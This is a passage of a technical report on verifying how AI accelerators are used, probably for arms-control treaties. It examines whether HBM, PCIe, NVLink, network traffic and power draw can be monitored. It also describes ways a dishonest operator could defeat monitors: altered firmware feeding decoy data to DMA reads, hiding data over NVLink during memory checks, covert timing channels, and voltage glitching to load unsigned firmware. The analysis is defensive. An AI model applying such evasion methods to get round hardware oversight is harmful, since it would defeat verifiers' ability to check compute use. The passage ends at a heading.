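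Leaving HBM unencrypted lets the accelerator keep its full memory bandwidth when the feature is on. On the encrypted link to the CPU, NVIDIA measured only about 4 GB per second, because the CPU could not encrypt data any faster. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting model weights from theft, states that HBM is left in plaintext because the accelerator needs the weights on every pass and encryption would slow each access too much. NVIDIA's choice is therefore only partial evidence of how hard HBM is to tap, since the company would have had a motive to leave it unencrypted even if HBM were somewhat easier to tap.

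A comparison of NVIDIA's products suggests that the memory's location also matters. NVIDIA's release notes on confidential computing (2025) cover several products, including the B200, a data-centre accelerator with HBM, and the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the processor's package. The notes state that the RTX PRO 6000's processor encrypts its traffic with external memory, but they contain no such statement for the B200 or the H100's generation. The comparison is imperfect because memory on a circuit board also tends to have less bandwidth, so its traffic takes fewer resources to encrypt. Still, it is consistent with the view that NVIDIA encrypts memory traffic where an outsider could tap it.

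Sources conflict on whether Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the performance of secure processors, reports that the B100 introduces HBM encryption. The more recent *CloakLM* describes HBM on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell as protected by access controls but unencrypted. The release notes do not mention HBM encryption, which weakly supports *CloakLM*. The sources do not conflict on the H100, whose HBM is unencrypted.

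NVIDIA's security promises stop at the edge of the package. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) aims for protection against "basic" physical attacks, including taps on PCIe and DDR buses, and excludes "sophisticated" ones. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the same technology, explains what this exclusion means. It assumes a powerful attacker who can intercept traffic between CPU and accelerator, rewrite firmware and remove the accelerator from the machine, but it does not consider one who opens the package to probe the HBM or the connections inside. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* similarly advises chip designers to assume that someone is watching PCIe, but says they may treat direct probing of HBM as impractical.

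Academic researchers have also built new security schemes on this assumption. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) reduces a delay that arises when an accelerator runs out of HBM and fetches data from the CPU's memory. The CPU has to encrypt each block before it crosses PCIe, and each encryption needs a number that has never been used with the same key. In the present system, both sides derive this number from the order of the transfers, so the CPU cannot encrypt a block in advance. *LÆGIS* keeps a table of the numbers in HBM, which lets the CPU prepare blocks early. In Yang and Jog's simulations, this made programs 2.2 times as fast on average, with the standard settings for fetching data ahead of time.

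The table must be protected from tampering. Older memory-protection schemes guard such numbers with a tree of cryptographic checks. Intel's SGX, for example, set aside a quarter of its protected memory for this kind of data. Yang and Jog leave out the tree because they assume that nobody can physically read or alter HBM, given the package's stacked dies and internal connections. They trace this assumption to Graviton, a 2018 design for secure computing on graphics processors, and cite a long list of later work that adopted it.

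This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because most of them adopt the assumption without testing it, and several do so because NVIDIA or Graviton did. None reports a serious attempt to tap HBM that failed. The better evidence comes from manufacturers such as Micron and Socionext, which wanted access to the connections for ordinary commercial reasons and had to find a workaround.

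The assumption also covers only physical access. *BOLT* (2025), a proposal for secure computing on accelerators with HBM, points out that memory in the package can still leak information to other programs that share it, or through the CPU that directs the accelerator. Such leaks might help an attacker steal a secret, but they would not give a monitor a reliable record of memory traffic.

### Which obstacles money could remove

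Baker and colleagues concluded that tapping an individual chip's connections to its HBM, or to other accelerators over NVLink, "would be very difficult". A developer would have to replace or modify some of the most advanced components in the machine, which carry terabytes per second. HBM also shares a package with the processor, which makes tapping it even harder. They thought taps further from the chip, on network cards and switches, would be easier to build, because those links carry around 100 GB per second, have more open specifications and use parts that an engineer can replace.

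In an existing accelerator, the HBM data bus is not exposed anywhere on the outside of the package, so no probe, however good, can copy the signals from its wires while the package stays closed. Opening the package to install a tap is conceivable as a laboratory experiment, but not as a way to equip thousands of accelerators that have to go back into service, because even manufacturers can't reattach a stack to an interposer in their own factories.

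The remaining obstacles are engineering and cost, which the industry overcomes every time it builds an accelerator. Factories routinely join thousands of microbumps spaced 55 micrometres apart. The base die of every stack receives the bus's full traffic without disturbing it, because the designers planned for the die's electrical load. A monitoring circuit in the base die could also receive the traffic without disturbing it, but the maker would have to put it there before assembly, and both parties would have to trust the result.

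Some of these costs may fall. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes SPHBM4, a variant of HBM4 that JEDEC is preparing. It uses the same DRAM dies but sends its data over 512 wires instead of 2,048, with each wire carrying four times as much. With fewer wires, the contacts can be further apart, and the stack can sit on the organic substrate without a silicon interposer. This might make it easier for a factory to add a monitoring chip to the package. The bus would be no more accessible from outside, because the memory and the accelerator would still share one substrate.

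## Can HBM be read through test ports, an opened package or the accelerator itself?

Nobody can attach a tap to the HBM bus from outside the package, but there are other ways to reach HBM. Memory makers diagnose faulty stacks after assembly through test ports. Laboratories press needles onto bare stacks and open finished packages to find defects. Other devices in a server can read an accelerator's memory over PCIe. For a verifier, these are poor substitutes for a tap, because the test ports and laboratory methods don't show the traffic of a working accelerator, and a read over PCIe relies on the chip that the verifier distrusts.

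### The test ports in the HBM standard

JEDEC's 2015 standard gives each stack two test interfaces. The accelerator controls the IEEE 1500 port, named after a general standard for testing blocks inside a chip. The memory maker uses the direct access port to examine the stack without going through the accelerator. Newer generations appear to keep both. *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (Patel, 2024) describes the IEEE 1500 port as part of every generation up to HBM3, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?* lists direct access ports among the usual features of a base die.

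Engineers use the IEEE 1500 port to find and repair broken connections, change the stack's settings, and read its temperature and serial number. The port is serial, so each output wire sends one bit at a time. With a maximum clock of 50 MHz and one output for each of eight channels, it can deliver at most 50 MB per second. At 2 gigabits per second on each data wire, the fastest example in the 2015 standard, a stack moves 256 GB per second, about 5,000 times as much.

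The port's EXTEST_RX instruction makes the stack record the signal at each microbump of a channel and send out the result as a string of 215 bits, but this is too slow to follow memory traffic. At 50 MHz, sending the string takes 4.3 microseconds, during which a working data wire could have carried 8,600 bits. The instruction also stops the stack from working as memory. The stack switches off its outputs on that channel, its contents become undefined, and the accelerator has to reset it before using it again. The stack's built-in self-test has the same drawback. JEDEC permits some instructions during normal operation, but they return information such as the serial number, temperature and settings, not the data the accelerator is reading or writing.

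The direct access port is more promising for a verifier because it bypasses the accelerator. Each memory maker defines the functions of the port's 60 signals. According to Synopsys, the maker of the four HBM stacks in Socionext's processor could use this port to test and diagnose the memory cells even after assembly.

Testing the memory cells, however, does not show which addresses the accelerator used, or when. A tester typically writes a known pattern into the cells, reads it back and looks for errors, while the accelerator's own commands and data travel over other wires. With the memory maker's help, a verifier might be able to pause the accelerator and read what the cells contain. This snapshot would be valuable because it would not have to come from the accelerator. But the maker would have to provide a command that leaves the contents intact, and something would have to keep refreshing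 the cells, which the standard requires every 32 milliseconds. The public standard does not guarantee that any maker's port supports such a read.

The accelerator can also lock the port by setting one bit in the stack's settings. Direct access then stays disabled, even through a reset, until someone cuts the power. A company worried about the theft of its model weights has good reason to set that bit.

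### Do the test signals reach the circuit board?

JEDEC requires the direct access signals to run to external pins on the package. Four stacks would need 240 pins, which is a lot for a package that may have only about 4,000 in total. The standard therefore lets the package designer bring out a subset of 20 signals for each stack and 18 that up to four stacks share, so four stacks need only 98 pins.

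The requirement covers only the package. JEDEC allows a product to leave the test ports unused, in which case the designer ties the direct-access enable pin to a low voltage. A board can therefore leave most of the test-port signals unconnected, and a monitoring module plugged into the server could not reach them.

Intel's *Stratix® 10 MX FPGA Development Kit User Guide* describes a board whose configurable chip has two HBM2 stacks in its package. For the interfaces to those stacks, the guide lists clock inputs, reference resistors and a few test points, but not the direct access signals. A production board might expose even less, since engineers buy development kits for experiments. But Intel's chip is not an AI accelerator, and it remains unclear whether NVIDIA's or AMD's boards carry the direct access signals.

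The manufacturers could settle the question by showing the verifier their circuit diagrams, or an inspector could trace the wiring of one board. If the signals stop at the underside of the package, a redesigned board could bring them out without changing the package. The verifier would then have a port for tests and perhaps snapshots, unless the accelerator had locked it.

A board is even less likely to provide independent access to the IEEE 1500 port, which connects the stack directly to the accelerator. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Practical Approach To DFT For Large SoCs And AI Architectures* explains that many pins in packages with HBM only connect dies to each other and cannot be reached from outside. Engineers therefore have to test some dies through others. This works for a manufacturer, but a verifier would have to read the stack through the accelerator.

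### Needles on a bare stack

Specialised test needles can probe an HBM stack's microbumps before the stack is packaged, but ordinary ones can't. *Verification of Singulated HBM2 stacks with a KGS Test Cell*, a 2017 presentation by Armstrong, Kiyokawa and Nhin, describes equipment that presses a microscopic probe against each of a stack's roughly 4,000 microbumps at once. The probe card, which holds the probes, spreads about 4,000 traces outwards from a 6 by 3 mm area. The card let the tester exercise all eight channels at 2 gigabits per second per wire, and simulations suggested that it could reach 3.2.

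HBM can be probed despite the fine spacing of its microbumps, but only under conditions that a finished accelerator lacks. Before assembly, the microbumps are exposed and nothing else is attached to them. The tester takes the accelerator's place, sending its own commands and receiving the replies. It also has a 50-ohm resistor at its end of each wire, which a working HBM bus lacks. A tap would have to connect to the same bumps while the accelerator was using them.

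The probes also damage the bumps. In a test at room temperature, one six-second contact left a mark 0.87 micrometres deep, and a second contact doubled the depth. Two ten-minute contacts at 105 °C left a mark 3.86 micrometres deep and almost 19 micrometres across, on a bump 25 micrometres wide. A factory can accept a small mark on a bump that it will soon cover with a joint, but a monitor would have to keep thousands of probes in place for years, next to a hot processor.

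### Opening a finished package

Engineers who diagnose failed chips sometimes need to reach the wires inside a finished package. Zee, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *EOTPR Fine Pitch Probing for Die-to-Die Interconnect Failure Analysis*, looked for defects in the connections between dies joined by a silicon bridge. These connections cannot be reached directly from the package substrate. The team removed just enough material to expose the bumps, then used a form of reflectometry, which sends a very short electrical pulse down a wire and times the echo to find how far along the fault lies.

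Their work shows that opening an advanced package does not always destroy it. With careful preparation, analysts can expose some of the internal bumps and preserve the connection they want to study. But the method measures the condition of a wire and does not record the data travelling over it. The analysts also do not need the sample to survive another five years of use in a data centre.

Even this limited access is difficult. EDFA (2026), a magazine for failure analysts, reports that specialists discussed ways to find defects in stacked HBM dies without preparing a sample first. They called for manufacturers to standardise how they design packages for failure analysis, and for closer cooperation between manufacturers, universities and analysts.

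Opening a package is more useful for checking what a prover has built. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes the structure and materials of the Micron HBM3E stacks in a commercial AI server. A verifier could have laboratories do similar work on accelerators taken at random from a data centre, to confirm the number and capacity of the memory stacks and look for components that should not be there. Baker and colleagues discuss going further by removing a chip's layers one at a time, imaging them with an electron microscope and comparing the circuits with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could save time by working on several copies at once or examining only the most sensitive parts.

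Suppose a prover has altered 1% of its 10,000 accelerators. If inspectors open 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), though they would still have to recognise the alteration. At $30,000 each, the destroyed accelerators would cost $9 million, which major powers could afford for a treaty between them. If the inspectors found nothing, they would have learned about the hardware but would still not know what programs the other 9,700 accelerators had been running.

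### Reading HBM over PCIe

Another option is to read the data through the accelerator, leaving the package closed. NVIDIA lets devices from other companies read HBM by direct memory access (DMA), and network cards can use the same mechanism. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that a monitoring module could plug into a spare PCIe slot. They note that each compute tray of NVIDIA's NVL72 rack has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be unused. The module could also replace the network card or the small board that manages the server. The management board would be easier to replace because the accelerator's performance depends on it less, but a module there would be off the main data path, so an attacker might find it easier to feed it false readings.

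A DMA read takes four steps:

1. The module sends a request over PCIe with the address it wants to read.
2. The accelerator's PCIe circuits check whether they should allow the request, and translate the address into a location in HBM.
3. The accelerator's memory controller reads that location over the HBM bus.
4. The PCIe circuits send the data back to the module.

The module controls only the first step. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated actor might be able to falsify these reads, because the reads pass through several components. Suppose a prover runs a forbidden model in HBM and keeps a copy of the approved model in the CPU's memory. Altered firmware could recognise the module's requests and answer them from the copy. The module would receive the approved model's weights, so a larger sample or a more thorough comparison would not expose the substitution.

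The reads would also be slow compared with the memory. The 128 GB per second usually given for an H100's PCIe link counts both directions, so data can leave the accelerator at no more than 64 GB per second. Reading all 80 GB takes at least 1.25 seconds, and in that time the accelerator can exchange 3.75 TB with its HBM. Model weights stay the same while the accelerator answers users' questions, but many other values would change during the read, so the module would have to pause the work to get a consistent copy.

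Petrie and Aarne describe a way to audit memory snapshots without sending them all to the verifier. The module takes snapshots at random moments and stores only a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each. At an audit, the prover has to produce the full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and input data that explain how one led to the next. This prevents the prover from rewriting its records later. But if the accelerator gave the module false data, the module would hash the false data.

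DMA monitoring also conflicts with NVIDIA's Confidential Computing. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, the feature blocked DMA from third-party devices. The block makes sense because a monitoring module that reads the memory looks much like an attacker's device. Petrie and Aarne thought NVIDIA might have to modify the feature anyway to make confidential computing work efficiently across several servers. Without such a change, the prover would have to turn the feature off while the module was reading. Baker and colleagues consider a similar compromise for monitoring network traffic, in which the prover would leave the feature off in regular operation and turn it on for occasional tests of a small part of its hardware.

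### Using the accelerator's own firmware

An accelerator also contains small processors that manage the chip. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly have 10 to 40 of them, and one, the GPU System Processor, can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Petrie and Aarne consider these processors especially promising for monitoring. New firmware, the low-level code the processors run, could inspect HBM from inside the package. Nobody would have to install a new device, and the prover would find it harder to interfere with signals that never leave the die.

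The manufacturer would have to help, because the chip accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. However, an attacker with physical access may be able to make the chip accept unauthorised code by disturbing its supply voltage just as it checks the signature. Chip designers have defences against this, such as repeating important steps and comparing the results, but a verifier would have to confirm that a particular accelerator had them and that they worked.

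The two parties would also have to trust whoever designed the accelerator. Normally a remote user checks firmware by comparing its hash with a reference value from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is the prover's ally, it could supply a reference value for dishonest firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could create the reference together by simulating a compliant startup on hardware that keeps the prover's code private. They add that the parties would have to prevent the designer from later signing a malicious update, and would have to check the hardware design for backdoors.

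The approved firmware would also have to stay in place between checks. Possible safeguards include a hardware counter that records any time the chip spends running other firmware, and randomly timed challenges that the chip must answer quickly. The counter is part of the suspect accelerator, so the verifier would have to inspect it as well. Using firmware might save the parties from building a separate module, but they would again have to trust the accelerator.

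### Filling the memory with random numbers

Baker and colleagues propose a check that is harder to fake. A monitoring device uploads enough data to fill the accelerator's memory, ideally random numbers, and then requests it back. The accelerator can't regenerate or compress random numbers, so it can return them only if it has stored them somewhere.

For an accelerator with 80 GB of HBM, the check could work as follows:

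1. The accelerator pauses its work, and the prover saves any data that it will need afterwards.
2. The monitor sends 80 GB of random numbers over PCIe. At 64 GB per second, this takes 1.25 seconds.
3. The monitor demands the numbers back, which takes another 1.25 seconds.
4. If they are correct, the prover reloads its data and resumes work.

The monitor doesn't need to store 80 GB itself, because it can generate the numbers from a short secret key and regenerate them to check the reply. It could also save time by requesting only a sample. If the accelerator had discarded 1% of the numbers, 1,000 requests for randomly chosen blocks would all miss the discarded numbers only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

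The result puts an upper limit on how much other data the HBM could have held at that moment. The monitor could not fill every byte because the accelerator's system software needs some of the memory. If the monitor filled 78 GB and got everything back, at most 2 GB of HBM and the 50 MB on-die cache would be left for anything else. A hidden model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, split over two accelerators, would need 70 GB on each and could not fit, but a model with one billion weights could just fit. The check would not reveal what the accelerator computed before or after the pause.

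It would also interrupt all work that depends on the memory. The transfers take 2.5 seconds in total, which is 0.07% of the time if the monitor checks every hour and about 4% if it checks every minute. The prover could save and reload its own data during the same 2.5 seconds, because PCIe carries traffic both ways at once, but only if it had somewhere fast enough to put the data. In a large training run the accelerators wait for one another, so stopping one could hold up thousands, and it would make sense to check them all at the same time.

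For an accelerator that only answers users' questions, the monitor could fill part of the memory with the approved model, since Baker and colleagues' check also works with known weights. If the weights took up 70 GB, the monitor would need to upload only about 10 GB of random numbers, which would take 0.16 seconds, and then ask for both the weights and the random numbers back. This is quicker but weaker, because the prover may have other copies of the weights to answer from.

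The prover might also be less willing to accept the check than a passive tap. The monitor must be able to write to the accelerator's memory, so a malicious one could damage a training run or plant false data. Both parties would need to be sure that the monitor could write only during the agreed pauses.

The main way to cheat is to use storage that the verifier doesn't know about. An accelerator could send half of the random numbers to a neighbour over NVLink, keep a hidden program in the freed space, and fetch the numbers when the monitor requests them. An H100's NVLink carries about 450 GB per second in each direction, seven times as much as PCIe, so this need not delay the reply. A prover could also send the hidden program's data out over PCIe while the random numbers come in at the same speed, then bring it back after the check. Or the prover could hide data in undeclared memory inside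 the package. Declaring a 96 GB accelerator as an 80 GB one would leave 16 GB to spare, although laboratories could discover this by opening a sample.

To prevent such transfers, the verifier could fill the memory of the CPU and every connected accelerator at once, and disconnect any storage it could not fill. Alternatively, it could monitor the links during the check. A module in the PCIe connection would detect data leaving by that route but miss anything that left over NVLink.

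## Which signals can a monitor still reach outside the package?

A monitor without access to the HBM bus can still reach whatever enters or leaves the package. An accelerator receives programs and data from the CPU over PCIe, exchanges results with other accelerators over links such as NVLink, reaches other servers through a network card, and draws electric current from the board. The monitor can copy and read the data on the links, while the current mainly shows how heavily the chip is being used.

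None of these links is as fast as the memory. Petrie and Aarne give about 3 TB per second for an H100's HBM, 900 GB per second for NVLink and 128 GB per second for PCIe. In Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's current generation, each GPU has 22 TB per second of HBM4 bandwidth and 3.6 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth, according to the NVIDIA specifications that Wccftech reproduces. At full speed, an H100's memory moves 3.3 bytes for every byte that crosses NVLink, and a Rubin GPU's memory moves 6.1, so even a perfect tap on NVLink would capture less data relative to the memory traffic on a Rubin GPU than on an H100.

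### PCIe, between the CPU and the accelerator

An accelerator gets its work from the CPU, which sends it small programs called kernels, the model's weights, the input data and the commands to begin, and later collects the output. On most servers, all of this crosses PCIe. Traffic to other servers usually does too, because the network card connects to the accelerator over PCIe.

The data travel in packets. A packet's header gives its type, the requesting device, the device that should answer, and the memory address. Many packets also carry a payload. A complete recording would show which kernels the accelerator received, which weights it loaded and what it sent back. The industry group PCI-SIG maintains the specification, so a tap's maker would not depend on one chip company to decode the packets.

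Baker and colleagues suggest that taps could log a random sample of an accelerator's traffic, including the kernels. The verifier would rerun some of those kernels on chips that both parties had secured, to confirm that the instructions do what the verifier thinks they do. It would then have to work out from the kernels and data whether the accelerators ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

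A tap on PCIe can be a passive copier or a device that every packet has to pass through. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ccAI*, built the second kind. Their purpose was to protect cloud customers' data on older accelerators that have no encryption of their own. The module sits between the accelerator and the PCIe bus, and works as follows:

1. Software in a protected area of the CPU encrypts the model and the inputs, and sends them over PCIe.
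2. The module compares each packet's header with tables of rules and discards packets from unauthorised senders.
3. It decrypts sensitive payloads, checks that nobody has altered them, and passes them to the accelerator. It also checks commands for tampering, but lets routine packets such as interrupts straight through.
4. When the accelerator returns its results, the module encrypts them for the journey back to the CPU.

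The module handles the traffic in plaintext, so a monitor in the same position could read all of it, while a thief tapping the bus would record only ciphertext. Wang and colleagues built the module on a field-programmable gate array and tested it with five accelerators from NVIDIA, Tenstorrent and Enflame, without changing the accelerators' software. This supports Petrie and Aarne's expectation that one device could serve many types of chip.

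The team reports a performance overhead of 0.05% to 5.67%. In the main tests, an NVIDIA A100 ran a language model with seven billion weights. The module added less than 1% to the total response time when the model processed one question at a time, and slightly over 5% for batches of 24 or more. With a 512-token question, the wait for the first token rose by 6.13%, which is above the reported range.

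The overhead was low only after considerable optimisation. Without it, answers took roughly nine times as long, because the module and the CPU constantly exchanged small requests and the encryption was slow. Wang and colleagues batched the requests, used the CPU's built-in encryption instructions and spread the work over more processor cores. A monitor's designers would have to take similar care with any exchange that delays the main traffic.

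Some of these results may not carry over to a verifier's module. The A100's PCIe link carries 32 GB per second in each direction, half as much as an H100's. The tests covered one accelerator answering questions, while training servers have eight or more that exchange data continually. *ccAI* also assumes that the accelerator's firmware is trustworthy, which a verifier cannot assume, and its module protects traffic but does not infer what the accelerator is computing. Still, the experiment shows that a device can handle every PCIe packet of a working accelerator at a cost that an operator might accept. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that operators would ordinarily tolerate 1–2% in added cost, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from senior leaders.

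### A CPU connection that bypasses PCIe

A PCIe tap may be less useful on the newest machines. In Vera Rubin systems, the CPU connects to the GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a version of NVLink for chips on the same board. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the link's bandwidth as 1.8 TB per second, seven times that of the latest PCIe. One CPU shares this bandwidth with two GPUs.

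If kernels, weights and commands travel over NVLink-C2C, a device in a PCIe slot will not capture them. It could still monitor network cards and storage drives that use PCIe. An in-line module like *ccAI*'s would have to sit on the board between the CPU and GPU, where there is no slot, and follow a protocol that NVIDIA controls.

This may not apply to every machine with Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA's datasheet, distributed by PNY, lists an eight-GPU system both with and without "Vera" in its name. The version without Vera presumably uses another company's CPU, which would probably connect over PCIe.

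### NVLink, between accelerators

NVLink carries intermediate results between accelerators. When an operator splits a 70-billion-weight model across two accelerators, each may compute part of every layer, and they must exchange partial results before starting the next one. In training, the accelerators also combine their gradients so that they all apply the same correction to the weights. A tap on NVLink could therefore help a verifier tell training from the use of a finished model and see which accelerators were working together.

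NVLink's wires run outside the accelerator packages, over circuit boards and, in rack-sized systems, through cables. They are easier to reach than the HBM bus but still hard to tap. An H100's NVLink carries 23 times as much data as a DDR5-4800 module, and a Rubin GPU's carries 94 times as much. At these speeds, an extra connection can easily spoil the signal, as on the HBM bus. NVLink is also proprietary, so interpreting the recorded data would require NVIDIA's help or lengthy reverse engineering.

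A monitor inside the switches would not need an added connection to the wires, because the switches already receive the signals and send them on. NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 servers contain four NVLink switches. If all eight GPUs communicated at full speed, the switches would handle 7.2 TB per second, or 1.8 TB per second each. In a Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs, the total is 260 TB per second. A verifier could not buy a replacement switch from another supplier. NVIDIA would have to build the monitoring into its own switch or license the design, and both parties would have to trust the result.

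Some switches make this harder because they can add up numbers from several accelerators and send on only the total, which saves bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne note that such a switch has to decrypt the data first, so it would need to be a trusted part of the monitoring system even if the main tap were elsewhere.

### Network cards and the edge of the data centre

The network card is a more practical place for a monitor. It is a separate component with a fairly standard interface, and some operators already substitute their own. Petrie and Aarne cite Amazon, which does this in its NVL72 racks. Amazon also uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers, so there is a commercial precedent for giving network cards a protective role.

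In Petrie and Aarne's proposal, a monitor would replace the network card or form part of a new one. The card sits on the main path between servers, so it can observe and block the traffic between them. It can also read HBM by DMA, with the weaknesses already described. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, which handles up to 100 GB per second, already contains programmable processors and encryption circuits. A network card is also usually simpler than a CPU, so an attacker has fewer places to look for flaws.

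Large cloud companies might resist because they have their own protocols for dividing a data centre among users, and their own hardware for network management and encryption. Petrie and Aarne think the companies could replace these with a monitored version, but at a high cost. The monitor would also have to keep up with new equipment. A table that the cloud vendor Spheron copied from NVIDIA lists 0.4 TB per second of network bandwidth for each Vera Rubin GPU. And a job that fits inside one server or rack may barely use the network.

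Farther out, a verifier can tap the links between the data centre and the outside world, where Cankaya and colleagues would put their fibre splitters. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would record the questions sent to an AI service, its answers, and any attempt to send a finished model out of the building, but they would not directly record the work done inside the data centre.

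A dishonest prover could still hide information in parts of the traffic that a recorder ignores, such as the exact timing of packets or the arbitrary numbers that network protocols put in packet headers. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway therefore replaces those numbers with random ones that both parties helped generate, and sends each packet on at a new time. This removes hidden messages from the headers and timing, but not from the content, which the verifier has to check separately.

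A verifier can also limit how much data passes without reading any of it. Scher and Thiergart consider a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Suppose that connection carries 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the data wrapped around each token in a streamed chatbot answer takes up about 200 bytes. At 200 bytes per token, the group could send 625,000 tokens per second. But exchanging the 140 GB of two-byte gradients for a model with 70 billion weights would take almost 19 minutes per training step. The limit would hold even if the prover encrypted everything. Its main weakness is that researchers are developing distributed training methods that exchange much less data.

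### How encryption blinds a tap

A passive tap on an encrypted link records how much data passed and when, but not what the data were. Fast links often use AES-GCM, in which the sender combines a secret key with a number it never reuses to generate random-looking bits that scramble the data. The same weights produce different ciphertext each time they are sent, so the dictionaries that let researchers interpret encrypted DDR traffic would be useless.

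NVIDIA's Confidential Computing is optional, and the links it encrypts vary by GPU generation. According to NVIDIA, servers with several H100s or H200s run it in a mode called Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink at or near full speed, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). NVIDIA says this encryption covers up to eight GPUs in the HGX B200 and B300. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* to protect a whole rack, over both NVLink and NVLink-C2C.

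As the overhead of encryption falls, operators have less reason to turn it off. A prover may also have a legitimate reason to want it, since the model weights would interest thieves as well as verifiers. If the parties agreed to keep encryption on, the prover would have to share the keys, which raises several problems.

Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the link encryption keys only to analysis chips that the prover oversees, but add that this depends on the accelerator. NVIDIA says that a Blackwell GPU never exposes the signing key with which it proves its identity. The link encryption keys are different, but if the chip never exposes them either, the prover could not disclose them unless NVIDIA provided a way to export them.

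The verifier must also know that it has the right key. AES-GCM attaches a short tag to each message, and decrypting with the wrong key normally fails the tag check. However, a malicious sender can construct a message that passes the check under two different keys and decrypts to different contents under each. The prover should therefore have to commit to each key before using it, for example by giving the verifier a hash of the key.

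Finally, the prover will want to limit what anyone can do with a key. With the key to a live session, a compromised monitor could read the traffic as it passes and, if the monitor sits in the path, forge messages. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the prover store the keys with its records and use them only after the sessions have ended, in a secure verification facility. They also note that a prover able to choose its keys freely might hide messages in them, so the two parties might have to generate the keys together.

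In Petrie and Aarne's design, the monitors do the encrypting, so they don't need the accelerators' keys. The operator first declares which accelerators need to communicate. Each monitor then generates a random key for its outgoing data and sends it to the approved recipients' monitors, protected with those monitors' public keys. The monitors encrypt everything that leaves their enclosures and decrypt what arrives, which gives them access to the plaintext. Accelerators outside the declared group cannot read the traffic.

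In this design, all of a sender's recipients share one key, so an attacker who broke into one recipient's monitor could read or forge that sender's traffic. Encryption also uses computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it takes about 75 operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for HBM. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load, and a monitor in a network card would have less traffic to handle than one on NVLink.

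### More data than a monitor can keep

Even an unencrypted link produces too much data to store for long. A tap would fill a 1 TB drive in one second at 1 TB per second, or in ten seconds at 100 GB per second, the speed of a fast network card. At 100 GB per second, a day's traffic at full load would come to 8,640 TB. Baker and colleagues conclude that taps would have to sample the traffic heavily, process it as it passes, or both.

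A useful sample has to include whole messages, because a few scattered bytes of a matrix reveal little. Suppose a monitor on a 100 GB per second link records for 10 milliseconds at a time. Each recording is 1 GB, so a 1 TB drive can hold 1,000 of them, or one every 86 seconds over a day. If the prover used the link for undeclared work for 0.5% of the day, about seven minutes, and could not predict when the monitor would record, the chance that every recording missed the undeclared work would be less than 1% (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

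On a Rubin GPU's NVLink, each 10-millisecond recording would be 36 GB. The same drive would hold only 27 recordings, and there would be an 87% chance that all of them missed the undeclared work. The monitor would need a larger drive, shorter recordings or a way to analyse the data immediately. If it did record the undeclared work, it would also have to recognise that the data did not belong to the declared job.

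The monitor could also store hashes instead of the data, as with the memory snapshots described earlier. With a 32-byte hash for each megabyte, the record of a day's traffic on a 100 GB per second link would take up about 0.28 TB instead of 8,640 TB. Cankaya and colleagues use this approach at the edge of the data centre. They calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

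Hashing moves the storage problem to the prover, who has to keep the originals. This is reasonable for the text of questions and answers, but hardly for the traffic between accelerators. The prover could try to regenerate that traffic by running the job again, but AI calculations on GPUs do not always repeat exactly, and a single changed bit produces a completely different hash. For links inside the data centre, the parties would have to make the calculations repeatable or use a comparison that tolerates small differences.

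### Power: measuring the memory without reading it

HBM draws current and gives off heat as it works, and both cross the package boundary. The heat mixes with the processor's and changes slowly, so the current is the more useful signal. Regulators on the circuit board supply the current through solder balls under the package. HBM needs different voltages from the accelerator's logic, so boards generally have separate supplies, or "rails", for it. A sensor on those rails could measure HBM's current separately from the processor's.

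That current depends on what the memory is doing. Opening a row, reading or writing data, and sending bits across the interposer all take energy. Idle stacks also draw some current to refresh their cells. If transferring each bit took 4 picojoules, traffic of 3 TB per second would use 96 watts, and half that traffic would use 48. After calibration, a sensor might be able to estimate how busy the memory was from moment to moment. By comparing this estimate with the processor's current, a verifier could distinguish work that keeps the arithmetic circuits busy from work that mostly waits for data, such as generating text one token at a time.

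The power rails on a circuit board are often broad sheets of copper, with no separate wire to clamp the sensor around. Voltage regulators can usually report their own current, but a verifier would then be relying on the prover's board. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring individual chips precisely may require changing the server to put a device between each chip and its power supply.

No such sensor could recover the memory's contents, because the current is a sum over thousands of wires. To a first approximation, the current depends on how many wires change state, not on which ones. If four of a byte's eight wires change, the 70 possible combinations all take about the same energy.

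The measurement is also far too slow. Capacitors in the package and on the board smooth out rapid changes before they reach an outside sensor. Even if the sensor takes 10 million samples per second, an H100 can move 300,000 bytes to or from HBM between samples. The data slightly affect total power, and researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover parts of neural networks. But those attacks extract particular facts about a computation, often from many repetitions, and do not produce a record of what crossed the bus.

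### Identifying a job from its supply current

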